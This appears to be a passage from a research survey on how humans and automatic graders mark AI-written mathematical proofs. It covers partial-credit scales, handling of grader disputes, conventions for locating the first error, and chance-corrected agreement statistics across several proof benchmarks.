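Some studies use a scale finer than pass or fail but coarser than 0 to 7. The experts for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, choose from six scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A fundamental logical failure gets 0.25, and a fault only in the explanation gets 0.9. The experts use general criteria adapted to each problem, and they also mark where they find errors in the proof. The judges for *Proof or Bluff?* similarly noted the first wrong or poorly explained piece of reasoning in a solution and classified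 the type of error.

Reviewers in the Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, gave each proof one of only three verdicts: "Correct", "Partial" or "Major Issues" (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026, *Ramanujan Challenge Results*). A correct proof can leave out steps only if they follow simply from standard methods in the field. The organisers posed eight research-level problems whose proofs they hadn't published, along with two open conjectures, all about formulas involving constants such as π. Anyone could submit a solution, and most or all of the participants used AI. Of the 137 proofs submitted for the eight problems, not counting earlier versions, reviewers marked 54 "Correct", 30 "Partial" and 53 "Major Issues".

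"Partial" covers both proofs that take a meaningful step towards the result but may be far from finished, and nearly complete proofs with a gap that isn't central. Luong and colleagues' guideline might give these 1 and 6 respectively, so "Partial" can't be reliably converted into an olympiad mark. A proof with a gap at its central claim is also hard to classify, because the gap is a major issue but the rest of the proof may still count as a meaningful step, which would make it "Partial".

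### Second readers and disputes

A marking scheme can't help a grader who misses an error, which is one reason to have a second person read the proof. The studies differ in how often they use a second reader and how they handle disagreements between the two.

| Study | Graders | Readers per proof | When readers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof or Bluff?* | 4 judges with olympiad experience | 2 | The reported score is an average |
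| *The Open Proof Corpus* | 13 judges with olympiad experience | 1, and a second for about 10% of proofs | A coordinator reviews the case |
| Ma and colleagues | 5 experts with competition experience | 1, and at least one more for 41% of proofs | The graders discuss the proof |
| *QEDBENCH* | 48 experts with doctoral-level training | 2 where possible | A third expert decides |
| Sorani and colleagues | 1 mathematician for the eight problems | 1 | No second reader; the reviewer can consult the problems' authors |

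Averaging is simple, but it can produce a mark that no grader thinks the proof deserves. If one grader gives the invented proof 4 and another gives it 6, the average is 5. A discussion or a third expert forces a decision about the disputed step, but this takes more time, and the most confident grader may prevail even if they are wrong.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, the coordinator used disagreements mainly to improve the instructions and to find judges who had misunderstood them. A higher proportion of proofs, about 35%, had two readers in a pilot phase of roughly 300 proofs, when the rules were still changing.

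Sorani and colleagues used a single reader because of limits on time and money. Participants in the Ramanujan Challenge sent 4,802 pages of proofs in 228 submissions, and only someone familiar with the research could judge them. One mathematician judging all eight problems may apply the same standard throughout, but any mistake or unusual preference also affects the whole set. The reviewer had AI-written summaries of the submissions and used OpenAI's Codex to help check parts of them, so AI tools partly took the place of a second reader.

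### What a marking scheme leaves to judgment

A marking scheme specifies in advance which results count as progress and how many points each is worth. This prevents a grader from giving 3 points for an observation that a colleague considers obvious. But these results usually come from known solutions, and a model may solve the problem differently.

If a proof by another route is complete, the mark is easy to decide. Under the instructions for *QEDBENCH*, any logically complete proof gets full credit, even if it doesn't resemble the reference solution. Sorani and colleagues received correct proofs that differed conceptually from the official ones. One of these, by a person with no higher education in mathematics, was simpler than the organisers' own proof.

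An incomplete proof by another route is harder to mark. On the fourth problem of the 2025 USA olympiad, which is about a triangle and a circle, the judges for *Proof or Bluff?* found 9 correct solutions among the models' 44 attempts. All 9 relied on long algebraic calculations instead of geometric insight, and most of the failed attempts tried the same approach. A calculation that stops halfway may not have reached any milestone from a geometric solution, even if only routine algebra remains, so the judge has to estimate how much of the difficulty the writer has overcome. The judges gave such solutions points "where appropriate" and decided for themselves how many.

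The same is true of a gap at the central claim. A scheme can allot 3 points to the claim, but the grader has to decide whether the argument for it is good enough to earn them. In the proof about n⁵ − n, this decision determines whether the mark is 4 or 6.

Finally, grading with points requires a pass mark. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) counts a proof in ProofBench as correct only if it has at least 6 points, one more than *The Open Proof Corpus* requires. A solution to the polynomial problem with a flawed lemma can get 5 points, so it would fall short of the 6-point pass mark.

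## Why do graders disagree about where an error begins?

Two graders can give the proof about n⁵ − n different marks and still agree that its error is in step 3. But graders who have to name the first wrong step don't always agree on which one it is. Sometimes they disagree about the mathematics. Often, though, they accept the same facts about every step and still choose different steps, because they differ on what makes a step wrong.

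### Rival verdicts on the divisibility proof

The divisibility proof is meant to show that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3. A grader can defend any verdict except that the error begins at step 1, which factorises p² − 1 into (p − 1)(p + 1).

Suppose the grader looks for the first step that the proof doesn't fully justify. Step 2 states that the product of the consecutive even numbers p − 1 and p + 1 is divisible by 8, but omits the reason, that one of them is a multiple of 4. A grader who thinks every reader knows this will move on to step 3, which uses the fact that 3 divides one of p − 1, p and p + 1 to conclude that 3 divides (p − 1)(p + 1). This follows only because 3 can't divide p, a prime greater than 3, and the proof leaves that out. So the first unjustified step is step 2 or step 3, depending on what the grader expects readers to know.

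A grader who looks for the first false statement accepts both earlier steps and stops at step 4, which wrongly claims that if two numbers divide N, then so does their product. A grader who looks for the first step that nobody could repair reports "none", because a few words would fix each of the three steps.

Steps 3 and 4 are more alike than these verdicts suggest. Each omits a condition that holds here. Step 3 omits that 3 doesn't divide p, and step 4 omits that 8 and 3 have no common factor larger than 1. They differ in wording, since step 4 states a false rule about all numbers, while step 3 makes a true claim about p alone. If the model had written "8 and 3 both divide p² − 1, so 24 does too", step 4 would have a gap but no false statement.

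Step 5, the conclusion, is correct under error carried forward and incorrect without it. This difference doesn't affect the first-error label if the grader has marked step 4 as wrong. But a grader might excuse the general rule as loose wording and object only when the proof relies on it, which would make step 5 the first error.

### A gap or a false statement

Some proofs contain gaps but no false statements. Take a proof that the numbers (1 + 1/n)ⁿ approach a limit as n grows:

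1. The numbers increase with n.
2. They never exceed 3.
3. An increasing sequence that never exceeds some fixed number has a limit, so this one does.

Every statement in the proof is true, but the proof gives no argument for steps 1 and 2, which require nearly all the work. A grader who looks for gaps reports step 1 as the first error, while a grader who looks for false statements reports "none".

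*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) records false statements as errors in model-written solutions to physics problems. Under its rules, an omitted proof or an unsupported but plausible claim isn't an error merely because its justification is incomplete. If a solution skips a derivation and the next step is wrong, the error is in that next step. This works reasonably well for problems with a final answer, where a bad omission may lead to a wrong result later. It would be too lenient for proofs, because a "proof" that only restated a true theorem would contain no false statement.

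Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, took the opposite approach. They used Lean to label the steps of model-written proofs, marking the first step that isn't justified, even if it is true. Zheng and colleagues fall in between, counting a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. They also encouraged annotators to use their own expertise to find errors beyond the listed types, so annotators could differ on which justifications a solution needs.

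A grader trained under one of these conventions may disagree with annotators who used the other about where an error begins. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested three successive versions of their automatic grader on the solutions from Zheng and colleagues, and counted how often it objected to a step before the one the human annotators had marked. The count rose from 158 to 236 to 379, as it would if the grader were learning to object to true but unjustified steps.

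Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that the difference in conventions explains most of their grader's weaker performance on this benchmark, but they haven't tested this. Only the last two versions share training data, and the counts don't show whether the steps in question were unjustified. Faulty labels could also have contributed, because Lean can reject a sound step for formal reasons. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5 check 30 steps that their procedure had labeled "unjustified assumption", it judged 13 to be sound. A grader trained on such labels might learn to reject sound steps. Reading the early objections would help distinguish these explanations.

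### A false lemma stated early and used late

Mathematicians usually state a lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main one, before proving the lemma itself. If the lemma is false, graders can therefore place the error at several different steps. Suppose step 2 of a proof states that 2^q − 1 is prime whenever q is prime. Steps 3 to 5 try to prove this, with an invalid inference in step 4, and step 8 applies the lemma to q = 11. The lemma is false, because 2¹¹ − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89.

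The first false statement is in step 2, but a grader who reads in order may accept it as an announcement of what the proof will show next, and mark step 4, where the reasoning fails. The error first affects the main argument in step 8. If step 8 had used q = 7 instead, the error would not affect the main argument even there, because 2⁷ − 1 = 127 is prime.

Yeadon and colleagues record the first false step, not the step most responsible for the final answer. They argue that judging responsibility would require a second, less reliable decision about what each error caused. Under this rule, the first error is step 2 for both q = 11 and q = 7. Wang and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that makes the proof "mathematically unreliable". Their definition is harder to apply to q = 7, because one grader could call a proof with a false lemma unreliable, while another could reply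 that the lemma is true in the only case the proof uses.

Kong and colleagues ask whether the error is fatal or recoverable. Their experts also suggest corrections, which makes the answer easier to check. With q = 7, an expert could replace the lemma with a direct check that 127 is prime. With q = 11, the claim is false, so the expert would have to find another way to prove the main result.

### Faults that no single step contains

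Suppose a proof has to show that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n, but omits a case:

1. Consider the numbers of the form n = 3k and n = 3k + 1.
2. If n = 3k, then 3 divides n and therefore n³ − n.
3. If n = 3k + 1, then 3 divides n − 1, which is a factor of n³ − n.
4. So 3 divides n³ − n for every n.

The proof leaves out numbers of the form 3k + 2. Step 1 contains no false statement, because it doesn't claim that its two forms cover every number. Step 4 is true, but the steps before it don't prove it. Under the guidelines from Pandit and colleagues, the annotator marks the last step, which is step 4. The automatic grader that Wang and colleagues built places the same fault at step 1, because it checks whether the cases are complete at the point where the proof introduces them.

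A proof that stops too early poses the same problem. One example in *LeanPRM* has to show that a sum of quadratic expressions equals zero at two different numbers. The first 18 steps reach an inequality, and step 19, the last, introduces the letter S for a certain sum. By convention, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label step 19 incorrect, although a definition can't be false. All four commercial models they tested accepted every step. A grader who checks only what each step contains can pass a proof that never reaches its conclusion.

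An incomplete list of cases can also contain a false statement. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that considers numbers α other than even integers. The proof asserts that each can be written as m + β, where m is an odd integer and β is at least 2/3 but less than 1. Human annotators rejected this step because it ignores the case where m is even and β is between 0 and 1/3. They also objected that the step applies Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly certain sequences spread out, without giving the estimate it needs or saying how to choose n. Graders could agree that this step is wrong while objecting to different things in it.

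In another of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-generalised. It made a general claim about an equality between polynomials but proved it for only one input. The annotators pointed out that the coefficients need not match in that case. For example, x² and x are equal when x = 1, but they are different polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B, an automatic grader from ByteDance, accepted the faulty step in both proofs. Pandit and colleagues see this as part of a wider tendency among automatic graders to accept poorly supported claims. Each example compares one human verdict with one model's, so neither shows that human graders disagree with each other.

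In circular reasoning, the fault lies in how several steps fit together. Suppose a proof must show that two angles of a triangle are equal. In step 2, the writer concludes that they are equal because the sides opposite them are equal, "as step 3 will show". In step 3, the writer concludes that the sides are equal because the angles are. Each step uses a true theorem, and a writer is allowed to use a result before proving it. A grader could mark step 2, which relies on a claim that the proof never establishes, or step 3, which makes the reasoning circular. A grader who checks each inference separately might miss the problem.

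### A valid step on a hopeless route

A step can be bad because it doesn't follow from what came before, or because the solution can't succeed unless the writer revises it. Uesato and colleagues included the second idea in their definition of a major mistake. The two definitions differ in this attempt to prove by induction that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is less than 2 for every n:

1. The claim holds for n = 1, because 1 is less than 2.
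2. Assume that the sum up to 1/n² is less than 2.
3. Then the sum up to 1/(n + 1)² is less than 2 + 1/(n + 1)².

All three steps are valid, but the bound in step 3 is greater than 2, so it doesn't prove the next case of the claim. The assumption in step 2 is too weak. The usual fix is to prove the stronger claim that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n, which works because the next term, 1/(n + 1)², is smaller than 1/n − 1/(n + 1).

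A grader who checks whether each step follows would accept all three. A grader who asks whether the solution can still succeed might reject step 2, because the writer has to replace it with a stronger assumption. But someone could argue that steps 2 and 3 are harmless, since the writer can leave them in place and begin a new induction in step 4. The disagreement is about whether abandoning a valid step counts as undoing it.

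The definitions can also differ in the other direction. Step 4 of the divisibility proof is false, but the next line reaches the right conclusion.

The second definition can be applied without human graders, at least for problems with a final answer. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which a model completes a solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. This replaces human opinion with a fixed procedure, but the result depends on which model completes the solution. A weak model might fail to reach the answer from a sound step, and a strong one might correct an earlier mistake, so that the wrong step is labeled correct.

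Yang and colleagues compared the labels that two models produced this way for 1,000 solutions. The labels matched for only 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions. So even an exact rule can lead to different labels when it depends on what a particular solver can do.

### Several inferences in one step

Combining several inferences in one step can make it unclear whether the step contains an error. Suppose a step reads, "n is a multiple of 4, so it is a multiple of 8, so it is even." The middle claim is false for n = 4, but the last claim follows from the first. A grader who checks only the start and end of the step would pass it, and one who checks every claim would fail it. The false claim would be much harder to overlook if each claim had its own step, which is why Wang and colleagues break steps into smaller pieces before checking them.

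A real solution in *LeanPRM* shows how this can happen. The problem is to show that among any 1985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Each of the nine primes below 26 appears in a number's factorization either an odd or an even number of times. This gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square.

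Step 5 puts an induction into one long sentence, removing matching pairs one at a time until at most 512 numbers remain. Step 6 applies this to the 1985 numbers and collects the square roots of the pairs' products into a set. Lean rejected the formal version of step 5, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues labeled that step an unjustified assumption. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first marked an error at step 6, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof.

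There is a plausible case for each verdict. Two different pairs can have the same product, as 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4². A set contains each square root only once, so it may have fewer members than there are pairs. In the prose, this becomes a problem in step 6, where the proof starts counting square roots instead of pairs, but the formal version of step 5 already uses such a set. The problem is also easy to repair, because multiplying two pairs with the same product gives the required fourth power: 1 × 16 × 2 × 8 = 4⁴. The models may have had other reasons for their verdicts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues write only that the argument in step 5 doesn't justify the count.

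### Solutions that correct themselves

Models sometimes correct a mistake later in the same solution. Suppose the divisibility proof had a sixth step: "The rule in step 4 requires two numbers with no common factor larger than 1, which is true of 8 and 3." The first false statement would still be in step 4, but the full text would now contain everything needed for a valid proof. A grader who looks for the first error would fail the proof, while one who marks the whole proof might give it full marks or deduct a point for presentation.

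The rule Uesato and colleagues used would label every step from step 4 onward incorrect, including the correction. Yang and colleagues propose two rules to avoid this. Under "error propagation", a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying something new. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach that has no errors. Under these two rules, steps 4 and 5 of the extended divisibility proof would be incorrect and step 6 would be correct.

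Yang and colleagues found that three process reward models used as graders were less likely to accept a solution that contained a mistake, even if the solution later corrected it. All the solutions they tested had correct final answers, but some were free of errors and others contained corrected mistakes. The most accurate grader judged 98% of the error-free solutions correct, but only 88% of the corrected ones. For the other two graders, the figures fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

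Graders can also disagree about exploratory reasoning, as when a model tries conservation of energy, finds that it doesn't solve the problem, and moves on to another method. Such reasoning was the largest source of disagreement in discussions among six annotators who tried out the labeling scheme for Yeadon and colleagues. The researchers decided that trying and discarding an approach isn't an error, but a false claim made along the way is. An annotator therefore marks a step that misapplies conservation of energy, even if nothing later depends on it.

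### Could a written convention remove the disagreement?

Asking graders to write down what they believe about each step before they choose where the error begins can show whether they disagree about conventions or about mathematics. For the divisibility proof, they might all write that steps 2 and 3 leave something out, that the rule in step 4 is false in general, and that a few words would repair the proof. If they then report different steps, a convention can settle which step to report. But if one grader thinks a lemma is true and another thinks it is false, they need a proof or a counterexample.

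Most of the disputes above would become easier with a written rule, but each rule still leaves something to judge.

| Dispute | Possible rule | What graders still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A gap | Mark the first step that needs an argument the proof doesn't give | Whether the intended reader could supply the argument |
| A false lemma | Mark the step that states it | Whether the lemma is false or only its proof is faulty |
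| A missing case | Mark the step that introduces the cases | Whether another case already covers it |
| Circular reasoning | Mark the first step that relies on a claim the proof never establishes | Whether readers may take the claim as known |
| A hopeless route | Ignore it and label only validity | Whether each inference is valid |
| A later correction | Judge only the corrected argument | Whether the correction works |

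The rule for gaps shows why more detailed instructions don't always help. Defining the intended reader as a first-year university student would exclude some unreasonable objections, but graders would still have to estimate whether such a student would see why 8 divides (p − 1)(p + 1). If the guidelines added a time limit, such as one minute, graders would also have to estimate how long the student would need.

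Conventions also don't help when graders lack the necessary mathematical knowledge. Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level expertise, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. The researchers gave them reference solutions to make the task easier. Although Yeadon and colleagues had a written definition of the first false step, the lead author still had to settle the labels of 42 of their 237 solutions.

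Checking a proof in Lean also requires judgment. A formal step can fail because the writer chose an unsuitable command, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a second model to judge whether each failure was in the mathematics or only in the formal syntax. Another grader could disagree with that model's decisions.

A convention of reporting the last step of every failed proof would remove all disagreement about location, but the step index would no longer show where the reasoning went wrong. Graders could also still disagree about whether the proof had failed.

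## How often do human graders agree under each method?

Human graders agree more often on whether a proof fails than on where it first fails. Different research groups have measured each kind of agreement using different problems, graders and rules, so the most direct comparison comes from graders who gave both verdicts on the same proofs.

### Two graders, the same 180 solutions

Fang and colleagues asked mathematicians to check model solutions to university textbook problems, most of which were proofs. One annotator labeled 600 solutions, and another independently labeled 180 of them. Annotators had a doctorate in mathematics or comparable research experience. They saw the problem, a reference solution, and the model's solution divided into numbered steps. They accepted or rejected each solution, and for each rejection they recorded the step with the first substantive error.

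| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, accept or reject | 89.4% | 84.9% to 93.1% |
| Cohen's kappa for accept or reject | 0.771 | 0.687 to 0.842 |
| Same first error, when both reject | 52.8% | 43.2% to 62.1% |
| First errors at most one step apart, when both reject | 76.9% | 68.5% to 84.1% |

When both annotators rejected a solution, they named the same step only about half the time. They chose neighbouring steps in another 24% of these cases and steps further apart in the remaining 23%.

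The intervals show how much the results could vary with a different sample of problems. The interval for the exact step is wide because it is based only on the solutions that both annotators rejected, probably about 85 of the 180, but its upper end is still far below the lower end of the interval for accept or reject.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the two annotators either named the same step or both answered "none". Annotators accepted about 48% of solutions, so the two probably both accepted about 43% and both rejected about 47%. If they named the same step in 52.8% of the solutions they both rejected, their answers matched on about 43 + 25 = 68% of all solutions.

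This is only one study, and it used one way of dividing solutions into steps, based partly on blank lines. Models often put blank lines around a formula, so two graders could object to the same claim but record neighbouring steps, one choosing the sentence and the other the formula.

The sample also contained many borderline solutions. Fang and colleagues had an automatic grader review each solution eight times, and they aimed to take a quarter of the sample from each of four groups:

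| Reviews that found no error | Share of all solutions | Accepted by human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% |

The two middle groups make up about a quarter of all solutions but half of the sample. Fang and colleagues describe weighting the rates to correct for this. If the agreement figures aren't weighted, they probably understate agreement on typical solutions. In the caption of their results table, Fang and colleagues also explain how entries "should be reported", which sounds more like a plan than a finished analysis. Someone should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

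### Correcting for chance

The raw figures of 89.4% and 52.8% aren't directly comparable, because two people are less likely to match by chance on a step index than on accept or reject. The step figure also covers only solutions that both annotators rejected, so it measures how often they agree on where the error is when they already agree that there is one.

Kappa can adjust for the number of options, but calculating it requires an estimate of chance agreement. The flawed olympiad-level solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected average about nine steps. If each rejected solution has nine steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, two people guessing would name the same step one time in nine, or 0.111.

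(0.528 − 0.111) / (1 − 0.111) = 0.47

This is still well below the kappa of 0.77 for accept or reject, so the number of options explains only part of the difference.

Assuming that the first error is equally likely to fall at any step favors the annotators, because first errors tend to come early. Zheng and colleagues found that many were in steps 0 to 3 of solutions to easier problems and in steps 1 to 5 of solutions to olympiad-level ones, counting from 0. In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics and science solutions that averaged about 21 steps. Errors were most frequent in steps 0 to 3, although reasoning errors became more common later on.

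Two graders who know that first errors tend to come early can agree more often by guessing early steps. Suppose a solution has nine steps, and 35% of first errors are in one step, 25% in another and 15% in a third, with the rest spread evenly over the other six. Chance agreement rises to 0.22, and agreement corrected for chance falls to 0.40. Longer solutions lower chance agreement and raise the corrected figure. With 20 equally likely steps, chance agreement is 0.05 and the corrected figure is 0.50.

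The same correction works when graders count as agreeing if their picks are at most one step apart. If two people each pick one of nine steps at random, there are 81 possible pairs of picks. In 9 of these they pick the same step and in 16 they pick neighbouring ones, so chance agreement is 25/81, or 0.309. The corrected figure is (0.769 − 0.309) / (1 − 0.309) = 0.67. This is much closer to the agreement on accept or reject, although neighbouring steps can contain unrelated claims.

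### Three to five experts per solution

Zheng and colleagues provide evidence from a much larger benchmark, ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions that twelve models wrote for problems from four public datasets. The datasets are GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (problems up to olympiad level). The researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers from each dataset.

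Three experts labeled each solution by giving the index of the first error or reporting that there was none. If they didn't all agree, a fourth expert and then a fifth labeled it until three verdicts matched. If no three of the five verdicts matched, as in a two, two and one split, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall.

For the solutions that remained, the share on which the first three experts were unanimous fell as the problems got harder:

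| Source of problems | Average steps, flawed solutions | Unanimous, flawed solutions | Unanimous, correct solutions | Needed a fifth expert, flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 12.1% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 26.6% |

These percentages are higher than they would be if they covered every solution, because the researchers discarded the most disputed ones. Across the whole benchmark, the first three experts were unanimous on about 66% of the remaining solutions. They can't have been unanimous on any of the discarded solutions, so they agreed unanimously on only about 46% of all the solutions they labeled.

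Three people are less likely to all agree than two, so that figure doesn't mean that Zheng and colleagues' experts were much less consistent than Fang and colleagues' annotators, whose complete verdicts matched about two thirds of the time. If each expert independently had an 80% chance of giving the usual verdict on a solution, two experts would both give it 64% of the time, and three would all give it 51% of the time.

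The table also mixes disputes about whether a solution has an error with disputes about where the error is. If two experts choose step 3, the table counts the solution as not unanimous whether the third chooses step 2 or reports no error. For correct solutions, though, any lack of unanimity must be about whether there is an error. On Omni-MATH, at least one of the first three experts reported an error in about 20% of the solutions that the group eventually judged correct.

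If experts disagreed about whether there is an error as often for flawed solutions as for correct ones, those disputes would explain 20 of the 52 percentage points by which Omni-MATH's flawed solutions fell short of full unanimity. Disputes about which step is the first wrong one would explain the other 32. The same subtraction gives 29 points for GSM8K and 32 or 33 for MATH and OlympiadBench, so disputes about the step may be about equally common at every level of difficulty. Harder problems would then reduce agreement mainly by making experts less sure whether there is an error. This estimate is rough because experts may not overlook real errors as often as they object to sound steps, or may do so more often.

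### When the first mistake is clear

Graders can agree almost perfectly on the first error if the task leaves little room for interpretation. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), people without special expertise labeled a model's step-by-step answers to four kinds of puzzle. At least three people read each of the 1,200 answers and stopped at the first incorrect step.

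Tyen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa but can handle any number of graders.

| Task | Average steps | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 11.7 | 0.979 |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 5.4 | 0.998 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 0.996 |
| Arithmetic with several operations | 5.0 | 0.984 |

In one example, the model has to sort four words: "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". In the fourth step, it combines its partial results but leaves out "hypochlorite". It puts the word back in the next step and its final answer is correct, but anyone who compares the fourth step with the original list can see that a word is missing.

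Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them are likely to be unambiguous, so the results don't show how well people would agree on proofs. However, people can agree on a step even when there are many to choose from. The word-sorting answers had more steps on average than the Omni-MATH solutions, and their readers had far less training than Zheng and colleagues' experts, yet those readers almost always chose the same step.

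The GSM8K result suggests that easy mathematics doesn't ensure agreement either. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge were unanimous on only two thirds of the flawed solutions to these grade-school problems. Since the mathematics can't have been the main difficulty, a more likely explanation is that word problems leave more room to dispute where an error begins. For example, one grader might choose the step that misreads the question, and another the step that uses the misreading in a calculation.

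### Agreement on pass or fail

*The Open Proof Corpus* provides the largest test of agreement on whole-proof verdicts. Two judges independently passed or failed about 500 of its 5,062 proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those.

Judges passed 43% of the proofs in the whole collection. If the pass rate was the same for the proofs with two judges, chance agreement was 0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51, and kappa was (0.904 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.80. Around 100 of these proofs came from the pilot phase, when the rules were still changing, so agreement under the final rules may have been slightly higher.

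Raw agreement and kappa for *The Open Proof Corpus* are close to Fang and colleagues' figures of 89.4% and 0.77, even though the corpus used mostly school-level problems and a more lenient standard for passing a proof. In both studies, two qualified people disagreed on about one proof in ten.

The coordinator of *The Open Proof Corpus* reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Clearer instructions couldn't have prevented these, but judges can usually recognise a missed error once someone points it out. By contrast, graders often still disagree about the first error even when both know about the same flaws.

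### Agreement on marks

Graders agree less often when they choose from several marks instead of two verdicts. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proof problems, grades progress from 0 to 3. Several people independently graded answers to 43 questions, giving 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of comparisons and within one point in 89.6%.

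The 56.2% for progress grades is only slightly higher than the 52.8% for step indices in Fang and colleagues' study, even though a progress grade has only four possible values. If all four were equally likely, two people choosing at random would match 25% of the time and be within one point 62.5% of the time. The table shows chance-corrected agreement for each kind of verdict.

| Verdict | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement |
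|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject (Fang and colleagues) | 89.4% | Not recalculated | 0.77, as reported |
| Pass or fail (*The Open Proof Corpus*) | 90.4% | 51% | 0.80 |
| Same first error, when both reject (Fang and colleagues) | 52.8% | 11% | 0.47 |
| First errors within one step, when both reject (Fang and colleagues) | 76.9% | 31% | 0.67 |
| Same progress grade (*IMProofBench*) | 56.2% | 25% | 0.42 |
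| Progress grades within one point (*IMProofBench*) | 89.6% | 62.5% | 0.72 |

On these assumptions, graders agree about as well on the exact step as on the exact grade. Whole-proof marking therefore seems to improve agreement mainly when graders only choose pass or fail, and this advantage shrinks or disappears when they have to say how good a proof is. But the problems in *IMProofBench* are harder than Fang and colleagues' textbook problems, and the corrected figures for grades and steps both depend on all options being equally likely. The usual grader of an *IMProofBench* question also knows its subject better than the additional graders in this test, so equally qualified experts might agree more.

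On the 0 to 7 scale, two graders choosing marks at random match 12.5% of the time and are within one point 34% of the time. To reach the chance-corrected agreement of 0.47 found for step indices, graders would have to give identical marks to about 54% of proofs.

Real marks are rarely spread so evenly. In *Proof or Bluff?*, most models averaged no more than 2 points out of 42 across six problems, so nearly every mark must have been 0 or close to it. High exact agreement on such a set mainly reflects how poorly the models did.

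Agreement within one point can be misleading even when the models do better. Luong and colleagues' guideline steers graders towards 0, 1, 6 and 7. If two graders use only these marks, they are within one point of each other whenever both give a low mark (0 or 1) or both give a high one (6 or 7). Agreement within one point is then much the same as agreement on pass or fail, and it doesn't show whether graders could agree on the value of a half-finished proof.

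Agreement on marks from 2 to 5 would be more informative, because awarding partial credit takes the most judgment in that range. A study could report how often the second grader's mark is within one point of the first grader's when the first is between 2 and 5. Combining these proofs with many obvious failures hides how often graders agree on them.

### Agreement on what is wrong

Graders can also disagree about what kind of error a proof contains. In *IMProofBench*, graders gave each attempt a progress grade and answered eight yes-or-no questions about it. Agreement varied considerably between the questions. *IMProofBench* concludes that graders largely agree on whether an attempt succeeds and makes real progress, but that diagnosing the exact errors in a failed attempt is more subjective.

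In *NaturalProver*, Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022) found the opposite pattern. They had university mathematics students judge short proofs written by versions of GPT-3, an early large language model. The students recorded whether each step was correct, whether it would help them prove the theorem themselves, and which kinds of error it contained, if any, such as an invalid equation or a misused theorem. They then rated the whole proof from 0 to 5 for correctness and for usefulness.

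Welleck and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. Overall kappa was 0.24, which they call "fair" agreement. It was fair to moderate for broad types of error but relatively low for correctness and usefulness. So the students agreed more on whether a proof contained a bad equation than on how good the proof was.

Several differences between the studies could explain this:

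- Usefulness is partly personal, because a hint that helps one student may be obvious to another.
- The rating scale for correctness has vague boundaries. A 2 means "serious logical flaws" and inadequate justification, while a 3 means "some gaps in reasoning", and many weak proofs fit both descriptions.
- Fleiss' kappa, like plain Cohen's kappa, ignores the size of a disagreement, which matters if Welleck and colleagues applied it directly to the ratings.
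- *IMProofBench* reports percentages, which don't correct for how often graders give each answer.

The kappa of 0.24 is far below the 0.77 and 0.80 for pass or fail, but it combines many different questions, and the students had only half an hour of training. It is weak evidence about how well experts agree on the much better proofs of current models. It still shows that whole-proof ratings aren't automatically more consistent than judgments about steps or errors. Detailed rules, a choice of only two verdicts, and a coordinator who followed up on disagreements probably all helped the experts in *The Open Proof Corpus* agree.

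### Agreement is not the same as correctness

Two graders can agree because they are both right or because they have both made the same mistake. *The Open Proof Corpus* uses its agreement rate to estimate how often judges are wrong. If each judge gives the wrong verdict with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

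The solution is p = 0.05, so a single judge would be wrong on about one proof in 20. Most proofs in the collection had only one judge, so about 250 of the 5,062 verdicts may be wrong.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an error that is hard for one judge to see is probably hard for another. Suppose both judges wrongly pass the same 5% of proofs, and each also misjudges another 4.8% that the other judge gets right. They would disagree on 9.6% of proofs and agree on 90.4%, as observed, but each would be wrong on 9.8%, almost twice the estimate. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to determine which error rate is correct.

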